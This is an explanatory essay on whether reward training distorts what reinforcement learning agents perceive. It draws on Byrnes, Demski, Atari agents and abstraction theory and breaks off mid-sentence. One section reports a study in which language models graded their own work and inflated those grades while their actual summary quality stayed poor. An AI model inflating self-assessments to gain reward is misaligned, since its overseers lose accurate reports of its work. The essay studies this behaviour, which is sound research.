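# Does reward shape what an agent perceives?

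## What does it mean for reward to shape perception?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Many agents start from raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and must turn it into more useful information, such as where objects are and how they move, before they can act on it. Perception here means that step. A program that sorts photographs usually learns this step from labels that people have attached to pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent may have only the reward to learn from. Its perception might then leave out whatever earns no reward. More worryingly, it might also register things that are not there.

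### The parts of an agent

In the 1970s video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each broken brick adds to the score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Breakout and six other Atari games from the screen image. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) point out in *From Pixels to Actions* that a person playing Breakout already knows from experience how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas the network had only the pixels, the paddle and the score.

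An agent's observation is what it receives from its environment at each step. For Breakout, that is a screen image, which Mnih and colleagues shrank to 84 by 84 grey pixels. One still image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so they gave the network the last four images. The same image can belong to several situations, each of which may need a different action, a problem that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls perceptual aliasing.

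The encoder is the part of the network that turns observations into a representation, the internal activity that the agent's later computations use. The Atari network took in 28,224 pixel values, and its last hidden layer, which can serve as the representation, had 256 units. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the encoding as $x_t = \phi(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation, $\phi$ the encoder and $x_t$ the representation. The policy, or actor, uses $x_t$ to pick an action, and the value function, or critic, uses it to estimate future reward. Neither has access to the pixels, so the policy cannot act on a detail that the encoder has dropped. Not every agent has both a policy and a value function. The Atari network had no separate policy. It estimated a value for each possible action and, apart from some random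 moves, took the action with the highest value.

Reward measures performance at one moment and value measures it over the long run, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the difference. Breakout needs both, because the point arrives well after the paddle stroke that earned it. The usual definition of the return, the quantity that the value function estimates, adds up all later rewards and shrinks each one according to its delay:

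$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17.

Some agents, though not the Atari network, also have a world model, which learns to predict what the agent will observe next, given its actions. In Breakout, it would predict the screen that follows when the paddle moves left.

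It also matters where the reward comes from. The Breakout score is an external reward, because the game computes it and the agent can change it only by playing. An agent can instead compute an internal reward from its own representation, for instance by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. *Reinforcement Learning* includes this arrangement in its basic diagram of an agent. When the reward is internal, a change in the encoder can change it directly.

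### How a gradient changes the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs. Training begins with an error, a measure of how far the output is from what it should be. The gradient is how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process many times. It computes the gradient backwards, from the output to the input, so an error about points can alter weights that deal with pixels.

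An example with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose an input is 1 when the ball is just above the paddle. The encoder multiplies it by a weight $w = 0.5$, which gives a representation of 0.5, and the value function multiplies that by a weight $u = 2$, which gives a predicted return of 1. The actual return is 3, so the squared error is 4. Its gradient is −2 for $u$ and −8 for $w$, so raising either weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, $u$ rises to 2.1 and $w$ to 0.9, and the prediction becomes 1.89. The error was in predicting points, but reducing it changed the encoder more than the value function, and the same ball now produces a representation of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

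### Predicting reward and maximising it

An agent has no formula connecting a game's score to the weights of its encoder, so it cannot directly compute the score's gradient with respect to those weights. Training methods work around this either by making the network predict reward or by making rewarded actions more likely, and the choice affects perception.

Mnih and colleagues chose prediction. They trained their network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and a target:

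$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the next situation. The term with the maximum estimates the return from the rest of the game. In a simpler variant, the network predicts only the immediate reward. Echchahed and Castro list this variant among the extra tasks that help to train an encoder.

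Maximisation works on the actions. In the method that *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) sets out, the policy's weights move along

$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\,\bigl(R - V(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability of the action that the agent took, $R$ the return that followed and $V(x_t)$ the critic's estimate of it. If the agent moved left and earned 3 where the critic had estimated 1, the difference is +2, and moving left becomes more probable on similar screens. If it earned less than the estimate, moving left becomes less probable. Where the gradient continues into the encoder, the encoder's weights also move in whichever direction favours the better action.

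When an encoder is trained to predict returns, errors in its predictions correct it. If it makes every screen look promising, its estimates exceed the returns that follow, and training lowers them. Training to maximise reward provides no correct value to compare against. An external reward still discourages some misperception, because an agent that moves the paddle to the wrong place misses the ball and earns nothing. With internal reward, this check can fail, which is why there is a worry that reward-trained perception becomes wishful.

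Prediction is also an imperfect safeguard. In the Atari method, the target includes the network's own estimate for the next situation. Mnih and colleagues note that such targets depend on the network's weights, unlike the fixed labels in supervised learning. An overestimate for one situation can therefore contribute to an overestimate for the situation before it.

### Routes from reward to the encoder

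Reward directly influences perception when its training signal changes the encoder's weights. Training the encoder and the policy together from reward alone is called end-to-end reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) described this joint training as the field's standard practice since the first Atari results. *CURL* (2020), a paper on another way to train encoders, describes representations in deep reinforcement learning as typically depending "almost entirely" on the task's reward function.

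Reward can also shape perception indirectly, through the data an agent learns from. A predictive, or self-supervised, encoder learns only from errors in predicting observations, without labels or reward, but the reward-trained policy still determines which observations it receives. Mnih and colleagues explain that when the action with the highest value is to move left, samples from the left-hand side dominate the training data, and the data switch sides when the policy does. They reduced this effect by storing a million recent frames and sampling from them at random. Even so, an encoder trained only on left-hand play will end up best at encoding left-hand play, whatever its training signal.

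Reward can also determine how much the encoder learns from each observation. Stooke and colleagues built an encoder that receives no gradient from reward, but for one maze task they sampled training scenes with probability proportional to $1 + \sum_t \gamma^t |r_t|$. Reaching the goal in that maze gives a reward of 10, so a scene immediately before that reward enters training eleven times as often as a scene with no reward to come. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each reward, a penalty of 10 would increase sampling by the same amount, and the encoder gets more practice on scenes that precede rewards or penalties without receiving any information about which followed.

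Reward can also shape perception through attention. An attention module assigns a weight to each region of an image, so that some regions contribute strongly to later computations and others hardly at all. If reward trains the module, it affects the encoder's input, even when prediction trains the encoder.

Reward shapes perception most slowly through design, when engineers try several encoders and keep the one whose agent scores best. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) uses a language model to automate that search. Evolution shaped eyes and brains in a comparable way, with surviving offspring in place of a score. Small design decisions also affect what an agent can perceive. Mnih and colleagues converted the Atari screen to greyscale before the network received it, so training could not bring the original colours into the representation.

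### Selection and distortion

Selection means that reward affects which features of the world the representation contains. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as 1, however many points the game awarded. Breakout gives more points for bricks in the higher rows, but under that rule every brick earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the encoder to represent a brick's point value. A representation without that information is less complete, but nothing in it is false. In a driving example from Echchahed and Castro, the representation can drop the colour of the buildings and the type of roadside tree but must keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles. Engineers often want selection. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* lists as an advantage of joint training that the representation can become more compact and more focused on the task.

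Distortion means that reward makes the agent represent the world inaccurately. Suppose a pattern of activity normally occurs when a ball is about to land on the paddle, and the policy uses it as a sign that the ball will land. Suppose training then makes the same pattern occur when the ball is going to miss, because reward has tended to follow the pattern. The policy would then act as if the ball were going to land.

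Some cases are close to the boundary between selection and distortion. If an encoder gives two situations the same representation, this is selection as long as the rest of the network treats that representation as "one or the other". It becomes distortion if reward leads the network to treat both situations as the more rewarding one. A random mistake is not distortion, because reward has to have caused the mistake. An over-optimistic value function is not distortion either, because the critic can badly overrate a position even when the encoder has placed the ball exactly right. The same is true of the two-weight network, which was still responding to the ball even though its response nearly doubled.

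### How to test for influence

The most direct test is to train one agent normally and another with the gradient blocked between the value function and the encoder. This block, called a stopped gradient, leaves the forward calculation unchanged but stops the backward one. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a software library for training networks, the gradient of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6 without the block and 0 with it. In the two-weight network, the block would hold $w$ at 0.5 while $u$ still rose to 2.1, so the prediction would improve only from 1 to 1.05. An experimenter can then compare the two agents' scores or, better, their representations, since two agents can reach the same score with quite different encoders.

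The blocked encoder needs something else to learn from, or its weights stay at their random starting values. Stooke and colleagues trained theirs to match each observation with one from slightly later in the same run of play. The experiment therefore compares reward with a particular substitute, and a poor substitute can make reward look indispensable. The position of the block matters too. *CURL* describes a version that stops the critic's gradient before it reaches the convolutional layers, which process the image, so the dense layers after them still learn from reward.

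A block also removes only the direct influence of reward, because the reward-trained policy still determines what data the encoder learns from. Training the encoder beforehand on a fixed set of recordings and then freezing it removes this indirect influence only if reward did not affect which scenes were recorded. Stooke and colleagues took their recordings from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, so reward had affected which scenes they contained. Recordings of random play, which they used to initialise some encoders, avoid this problem.

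A probe tests whether a representation contains a particular feature. The experimenter freezes the encoder, records its activity $h$ on many screens, and trains a small extra model to predict, say, the ball's position from that activity. The linear form is $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. Such a simple model can compute little itself, so if it succeeds, the information was already there in an accessible form. If it fails, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), either the information is absent or the probe is too simple to extract it. The review adds that a representation can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also urges caution about success, because researchers have interpreted it in several ways, from evidence that the representation is good to evidence only that the information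 in it is readable.

Probes are better at detecting selection than distortion. A probe learns its own mapping from the encoder's activity to position, so if the encoder consistently swapped left and right, the probe would learn the reversed code and still score perfectly. To detect distortion, an experimenter has to check which direction the probe's errors are biased in and whether that bias shifts with the reward.

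Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly a network responds to different situations, without requiring the experimenter to train a readout for any feature. Neuroscientists developed it to compare activity across brain regions and species, and *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses it to study artificial networks. The experimenter presents a set of situations to the network, records the activity for each, and computes the similarity of every pair of activity patterns, typically as the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for patterns at right angles. The resulting table holds these similarities instead of raw activity, so experimenters can compare networks of different designs, or a network with a brain.

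Suppose two networks are shown three Breakout screens: one with the ball on the left and the wall intact, one with the ball on the left and half the wall gone, and one with the ball on the right and the wall intact. If one network responds almost identically to the two screens with the ball on the left, it has organised its representation around the ball, whereas if the other responds almost identically to the two with an intact wall, it has organised its representation around the bricks. If the networks differ only in their training signal, the signal is probably the reason. Halvagal and colleagues compare the average similarity of pairs of screens that share some property, such as the same best action, with the average over all pairs. They do this before and after training because even a network with random weights responds more similarly to some screens than to others. High similarity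 between a safe ball and a lost one would not show whether the network had merged the two or mistaken one for the other. To find out, an experimenter has to trace the activity into the value estimate and the movement of the paddle.

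## Why might an agent trained on reward see what it wants to see?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong that reward should not train the brain's sensory processing. He reasoned that an animal built that way would come to see whatever it liked seeing. The argument doesn't depend on neurons, so it applies equally to an encoder.

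### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's first example was a person who finds ocean views rewarding. He assumed that the reward arrives once the person's visual system has classified the scene as an ocean. Reinforcement learning changes whatever it trains in the direction of more reward. If it trains only the person's decisions, the person goes to the coast more often. If it trains the visual system too, classifying car parks as ocean is an easier way to get the reward. Nothing in the training signal favours the trip to the coast, so Byrnes expected the visual system to end up classifying every scene as a beautiful ocean.

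An animal that saw what it wanted to see would not survive long, so Byrnes inferred that something other than reward must train sensory processing, and he proposed predictive learning. If the visual system predicts waves but the eyes are pointed at parked cars, the prediction error corrects the system towards seeing cars, however pleasant the waves would have been. Prediction errors also contain more information than reward, which is a single number, because a prediction can be wrong in a different way at every point of the image. Byrnes compares a prediction error to a teacher's comment on an essay that says "try shorter paragraphs", and reward to a comment that says only that the essay was bad.

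One commenter thought this was a good argument against training perception with reward alone, but a weaker one against using reward at all. Byrnes has since narrowed the claim. He changed "involved" to "directly involved" because reward can steer attention, which affects what a predictive system learns. He then limited the claim to low-level sensory processing after accepting that at least one higher visual area is an exception.

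Byrnes also replaced the ocean example. He thinks people have some innate taste in scenery, which the brainstem computes from visual signals by simple rules that learning doesn't alter. If so, calling a car park an ocean would bring no extra reward. His better example is a school report card. A row of A+ grades is rewarding, but the brainstem can't read, so the reward has to depend on how the learned parts of the brain interpret the page. In a note added a year and a half after the post, he warns readers not to assume he still endorses everything in it.

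### Ned and the spider

*Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a second case. A designer rebuilds a human brain so that a single error signal can adjust every connection in it. Whenever something very bad happens, the signal travels back through the preceding moments and changes the connections to make that event less likely. The designer tests this on a man called Ned, who goes camping in the Australian outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him.

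The alarm changes Ned in several ways at once. Camping in the outback becomes less appealing, which is what the designer wanted and is ordinary learning by the policy. Ned also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, which influences his perception indirectly by cutting off the data. Finally, his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider, which is distortion.

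All of these changes make the alarm less likely, and nothing in the error signal distinguishes them. This result depends on the alarm itself being the bad event. If the signal came only from spider bites, failing to recognise spiders would get Ned bitten more often, and the same learning rule would make him better at recognising them.

Byrnes doesn't think a cleverer reward can fix the problem. He told a commenter that reward can't teach an agent that faking its reward is bad, since faking it brings a high reward by definition. The remedy has to be in the architecture, with different training signals for different parts. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a young songbird, where a single reward signal can't train the whole brain. The part that controls the voice should get more reward the better the song sounds, but the part that divides the day between singing and foraging should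 find practice more rewarding the worse the song sounds.

### A worked example with grades

Suppose the grade on the report card is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. The encoder always represents a good grade as good, but it represents a bad grade as good with probability $q$. It is accurate at $q = 0$ and represents every grade as good at $q = 1$.

Suppose first that the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its representation is "good". Its expected reward is

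$$0.3 + 0.7q$$

so each rise of 0.1 in $q$ adds 0.07. Training drives $q$ to 1, where the agent collects the full reward every time and the representation holds no information about the grade.

Now suppose that a teacher pays the reward, and pays it for acting rightly on the true grade: revising after a bad one and resting after a good one. If the policy acts on the representation, it gets every good grade right and every bad grade that the encoder recognises. The expected reward becomes $0.3 + 0.7(1 - q)$, or

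$$1 - 0.7q$$

and training drives $q$ to 0.

Prediction has the same effect. Suppose that the school sends a letter about a resit after every bad grade, and that a predictor has to estimate from the representation how likely a letter is. When the representation is "bad", a letter is certain. When it is "good", the chance of a letter is $0.7q/(0.3 + 0.7q)$, and even the best predictor has an expected squared error, averaged over all cards, of

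$$\frac{0.21\,q}{0.3 + 0.7q}$$

This error grows with $q$, so training that reduces it drives $q$ to 0.

| Training signal | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 1$ | Training drives $q$ to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a "good" representation | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Reward for acting rightly on the true grade | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Error in predicting the letter | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0 |

Both safeguards can fail. If the school sent the letter to everyone, the predictor would be right whatever the encoder did, so prediction would not affect $q$. The teacher's reward works only while the policy depends on the representation. Once $q$ exceeds 3/7, a "good" representation is more likely to come from a bad grade than a good one, so the best policy is to revise every time. That policy earns 0.7 whatever the value of $q$, so the reward stops correcting the encoder.

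The example also gives an answer to the commenter who asked whether reward might safely play some part. Let the encoder train on the prediction error and, at half weight, on the reward for a "good" representation. The net push on $q$ is then

$$0.35 - \frac{0.063}{(0.3 + 0.7q)^2}$$

which is negative when $q$ is below about 0.18 and positive above it. An encoder that starts out nearly accurate becomes fully accurate, while one that starts out worse ends up representing every grade as good. If the reward's weight is below 0.09, prediction wins from any starting point, and if it is above 1, reward does. So the commenter was right that some reward can be harmless, at least in this toy case, but how much depends on how well the encoder already sees.

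### Demski's two-part agent

Byrnes's architectural remedy draws on *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment. Demski asks how a learner can use feedback about its overall performance to improve particular parts of its strategy. He argues that learning to predict differs fundamentally from learning to act.

A predictor can get its gradient, meaning how to adjust its prediction, directly from the outcome. If a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance and it rained, the forecast should have been higher, and you don't need an experiment to find that out. When an agent earns 3 points after twenty actions, the score doesn't show which actions earned the points or what different actions would have earned, so the agent can't determine whether 3 is a good result. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap.

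Actor-critic methods first learn to predict reward, then use those predictions to judge actions. If the critic's estimate rises after an action, the action was probably good. Demski generalises this into an agent with an epistemic part, which learns what is true, and an instrumental part, which learns what to do. The instrumental part gets its gradients from the epistemic part, so the epistemic part has to be "incorruptible", meaning that the instrumental part's interests must not shape the epistemic part's conclusions.

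Demski gives an example of corruption from the 1970s, when the computer scientist John Holland began work on programs made of many small rules that rewarded one another for useful work. In one scheme, each rule passed part of its reward back to the rule that had activated it. Some rules accumulated reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves, and the programs never fully overcame these parasitic rules. A perceptual system rewarded for pleasant conclusions would be open to the same kind of abuse.

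Demski labels the essay "slightly crazy" and has doubts about the split. One is that an agent with limited computing power can't predict everything, so it needs its goals to determine that the traffic is worth predicting and the pattern on the carpet isn't. Yet letting goals into the epistemic part risks the corruption that the split was supposed to prevent. Demski does not see how to let goals select what the agent predicts without also letting them distort the predictions.

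His other doubt is whether such a thing is a single agent at all, since one part maximises reward and the other maximises accuracy. An agent able to rewrite itself might remove the division. Byrnes disagrees. In *Reward Is Not Enough* he says that if he could edit his own brain, he wouldn't make his visual system pursue the same reward as his decisions, because he wants an accurate picture of the world. For much the same reason, he would happily own a chess program that didn't pursue his goals. But he adds that the part with different goals mustn't itself be a powerful agent pursuing them. An encoder that only predicts images seems to meet that condition.

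Readers also challenged Demski's claim that learning to act requires a separate predictor. One pointed to REINFORCE, a reward-maximising method that needs no critic. Demski eventually accepted it as a plausible counterexample, though methods without a critic have much noisier gradients. His essay had already given evolution as another counterexample, since it selects directly on reproductive success. But evolution works through the deaths of animals, so it can't teach one animal within its lifetime. These counterexamples weaken the case that an agent must have a predictive part, but not the case for protecting perception if reward can distort it.

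### Cannell's objection

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Jacob Cannell wrote that a learner that turned every scene into an ocean "sounds like a broken implementation" of reinforcement learning. Image classifiers had already learned good visual features when trained end to end, with the error at the output adjusting every layer. The Atari agents used the same design, but replaced the labels with a signal derived from the score, and learned to see well enough to play. If end-to-end training made agents see what they wanted to see, the Atari agents should have failed.

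Byrnes answered that his argument doesn't apply to Atari agents. The failure he had in mind can happen only if the reward depends partly on the output of the agent's own world model and training changes the world model to increase that reward. The Atari score comes from outside the agent, like the teacher's reward of $1 - 0.7q$ in the grades example.

Cannell didn't think the source of the reward mattered. Internal rewards might even work better, because they can arrive more often, if they reasonably approximate what the agent ought to pursue. On this view, an agent rewarded for an A+ would learn to read report cards better to predict and obtain that reward.

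The grades example shows a problem with this reply. At $q = 0$, the reward for a "good" representation is a perfect measure of whether the grade is good. Training then raises $q$, and the measure gets worse because the agent is learning from it. A reward that is a reasonable approximation at the start of training can therefore be useless by the end. Training the encoder to predict an internal reward instead of maximising it doesn't help either. If the reward is 1 for every "good" representation, a critic that reads the representation can predict the reward perfectly at any value of $q$, including 1. Prediction keeps perception accurate only when the encoder can't control what is being predicted, as with the school's letter.

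The Atari evidence is also narrower than Cannell suggests. The Atari network learned by predicting returns, so its perception had two safeguards, the external score and the prediction error. Its success is weak evidence about an agent that has neither.

Byrnes also pointed out that Atari agents train in episodes. An agent that misjudges its situation and dies in a snake pit starts the next game with improved weights, but an animal that dies can't try again. He asked for an example of end-to-end reinforcement learning that works in a single continuous life, from random starting weights, in a partly unknown world that can kill the learner and offers no frequent, reliable reward. Cannell agreed that Atari training works across lives as well as within them, unlike an animal's learning, but didn't give an example.

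However, episodes matter less than the source of the reward. They help when a mistake is fatal, but an agent that misreads a bad grade and fails the resit can learn from that within the same life. If the reward is for a "good" representation, more episodes only give training more opportunities to increase $q$.

### When misperception has a price

Most real cases mix the two kinds of reward. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander (2022) uses the example of a lion to make an argument like Byrnes's. Recognising a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from pleasant and unpleasant outcomes would learn not to recognise lions, and then a lion would eat you. Alexander concludes that some brain regions learn from such outcomes, while others, including the visual cortex, don't.

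Several readers objected, and Alexander collected their replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One of them, Phil, pointed out that being eaten ruins your day much more than seeing the lion does, so a learner that maximises total reward should want to see it. The grades example can include this by adding the teacher's reward, with weight $c$, to the reward for a "good" representation:

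$$0.3 + 0.7q + c\,(1 - 0.7q)$$

The slope is $0.7(1 - c)$. If the outside consequences are worth more than the pleasure of seeing a good grade, $c$ is above 1 and training drives $q$ to 0, as in the lion example, where $c$ is very large.

The later the consequences of a misperception arrive, the less they count in training. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a consequence worth 10 that arrives a year later counts as about 0.26, too little to outweigh an immediate pleasure worth 1. Another reader, KJZ, suggested that this is the difference between misperceiving a lion and misreading a tax bill, since the tax authority may take years to act. A learner would also have to connect the fine to a letter it had misread months before.

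Alexander answered with a case in which $c$ is zero. Someone buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no later event corrects a misreading, yet nobody starts to see red arrows as green. So something other than delayed consequences must keep human perception accurate here. It could be prediction that reward can't override. Alexander mentions another possibility, that the visual system might be unable to change how it sees one arrow without damaging vision in general. This would protect an end-to-end agent too, at least where it uses the same features for many tasks. The thought experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

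Byrnes's argument still holds after these exchanges, but only under certain conditions. At least part of the reward must depend on the encoder's own output. The training signal from that reward must reach the encoder and push it towards more reward, and any predictive training of the same weights must be too weak to prevent this. The consequences of misperception must also fail to correct it, either because there are none outside the agent or because they are smaller than the gain, arrive too late for the learner to connect them with the mistake, or kill a learner that can't start again. An agent playing Breakout for points fails the first condition. A person reading a report card meets it, so keeping their perception accurate depends on protecting the training signal.

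### A test with self-awarded grades

Researchers can test this with language models, because a model can grade its own work and receive the grade as its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came only from an external score. In the control condition, the model gave no grades and trained on the external score alone.

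Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the best strategy under certain assumptions. Suppose an inflated grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Inflating at every step earns a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing honest work once and inflating ever after earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the honest step lowers the total by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. Similarly, in the school example, an accurate encoder earns 0.3 for its representations and would gain 0.7 by misreading every bad grade. The difference doesn't depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, so caring more about the future doesn't make the agent honest. That holds only because the proof assumes that the agent can inflate the grade in every situation and that doing so never lowers later rewards, as in the Bitcoin arrow example but not the lion example.

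The models behaved much as the proof predicts, most clearly on summaries. When Llama's own grades were its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. The gap between grade and quality on this task reached about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence not caused by the link to reward. On film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong, self-rewarding models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

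The result is at best suggestive evidence about perception, because Africa and Ting didn't examine the representations behind the model's grades. The model may have represented a bad summary as good, or it may have represented the summary as bad and still given it a high grade. Only the first would be distorted perception. In the school example, the assessment can't differ from the representation because the reward depends directly on the representation, but a language model has many layers between its reading of a text and the grade it prints. The experiment does confirm that rewarding a self-assessment can make it diverge from the facts within 500 rounds of training, and that an external reward removes most of the incentive for this.

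### What prediction leaves open

An agent can influence what it comes to believe even if reward never trains its perception directly. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes (2023) notes that people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. One look at an empty wallet corrects the belief that it is full, because prediction, rather than the wish for money, trains the brain's world model. His *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2022, since revised) explains that predictive learning limits which thoughts are possible, and reinforcement learning chooses among those that remain. Byrnes can therefore choose to imagine a cat on his desk, but he can't will himself to see one when none is there.

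Those choices include where to look. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't decide to believe it, but he can search for news of violent socialists, read the first fifty stories and avoid thinking about how he picked them. His world model then learns the belief from those stories, by the same process that corrected him about the wallet. Each story may be accurate, but together they mislead him about socialists in general. Alexander noticed the same difficulty with the lion. Turning your head towards a yellowish blob is an action, so reward can discourage it, even if reward can't change what you see once you have turned.

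How much this matters again depends on the consequences of being wrong. Byrnes observes that people rarely deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they would soon get wet, but often do about politics, where a false belief has almost no effect on the believer. He expects the same of future AI systems. He thinks an AI is unlikely to do original science unless it can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, and that these abilities will leave it open to some motivated reasoning. He also expects a sufficiently capable system to notice the problem and learn habits that correct for it, as careful people do.

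## What does a network trained only on reward learn to represent?

An agent playing for an external score gains nothing by misperceiving the ball, but it may not need to perceive most of the screen. Reward can therefore still influence which parts of the screen it perceives. Theory sets a limit on how much the agent could leave out without losing reward, and experiments on trained networks give some idea of how much they do leave out.

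### Differences an agent can ignore

The theory treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$. Each state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps every state to an abstract state. It works like an idealised encoder, because the rest of the agent can't distinguish two states that map to the same abstract state.

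*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's distance from the side walls doesn't affect its best move or its return. An abstraction can drop this distance, which reduces a hallway $N$ squares wide and $M$ squares long from $N \times M$ states to $M$.

The strictest rule for merging states is bisimulation. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$ of bisimilar states,

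$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(s,a,C) = P(t,a,C)$$

where $P(s,a,C)$ is the total probability that action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to some state in $C$. In words, each action earns the same reward in both states and is equally likely to lead to any given class of interchangeable states. Squares side by side in the hallway meet this condition, so merging them costs the agent nothing.

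However, bisimulation misses some obvious similarities. Halvagal and colleagues give the example of a two-by-two grid where the agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward at the top right. The other two squares are each one move from the goal, but they aren't bisimilar because moving up from the bottom right reaches the goal, while moving up from the top left hits a wall and earns nothing.

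A looser rule also allows actions to change their names. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework for this from homomorphisms, which are mappings that preserve the structure of a decision process. For a symmetry $g$ that maps states by $g_s$ and actions by $g_a$, the conditions are

$$P(s,a,s') = P(g_s s,\; g_a a,\; g_s s') \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) = r(g_s s,\; g_a a)$$

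In the small grid, $g_s$ reflects the squares across the diagonal from start to goal, and $g_a$ swaps up with right and down with left. Moving up from the bottom right reaches the goal, and so does its mirror image, moving right from the top left. The other moves match in the same way, so the homomorphism merges the two squares that bisimulation kept apart. The full grid has 16 state-action pairs, but an agent that treated mirror images as the same would need to learn only 8 values.

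To use the smaller solution, the agent has to translate "move to the goal" back into "up" or "right". It couldn't do this if the encoder merged the two squares completely, because the policy would have no information about which square the agent was in. A network that uses the symmetry should therefore represent the two squares similarly but not identically.

### Keeping only the best action

An agent can discard even more information if it only needs to act well. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier proposals for state abstraction into five kinds. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises what each kind preserves and whether an agent can still find the best policy. The table lists them from finest to coarsest. Planning here means computing a policy from a known model of the task, and Q-learning means learning action values from experience, as the Atari agent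 did.

| States may merge if they share | Planning finds the best policy | Q-learning finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions for every action | yes | yes |
| action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| action values under the best policy | yes | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes | yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| the best action | not always | not always |

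The last rule merges $s$ and $t$ whenever

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(t,a)$$

where $Q^*$ is the return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards.

Walsh and colleagues compare three of these rules in a grid where the agent can also change a colour and a counter, each with a penalty. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so an abstraction that preserves all action values has to keep the colour. Changing the colour is never the best action, so an abstraction that preserves the best action and its value can keep only the two position coordinates. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can keep just one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone produces a worse policy.

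An agent can choose badly even when its representation still determines the best action everywhere. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Opening the left door gives a reward of -1 and leads to a room where pulling a lever gives 10. Opening the right door gives 0 and leads to a room where pulling the lever gives 1. Pulling the lever is the best action in both rooms, so the last rule merges them. Q-learning then has a single value for the two rooms, and whatever that value is, it estimates the left door to be worth 1 less than the right. The agent takes the right door and gets a total reward of 1 instead of 9.

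A method that adjusts the policy directly could still succeed, because the policy "open the left door, then pull" is available to it and earns the most reward. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may work where Q-learning fails. So even with the same rewards, an agent needs to represent the difference between the rooms if it learns values, but not if it learns only a policy.

### World models that only get values right

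The same question arises for an agent with a world model. Such a model usually learns to predict what happens next in full. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should instead model what its planning will use. Planning by values uses a model through one calculation, the Bellman update:

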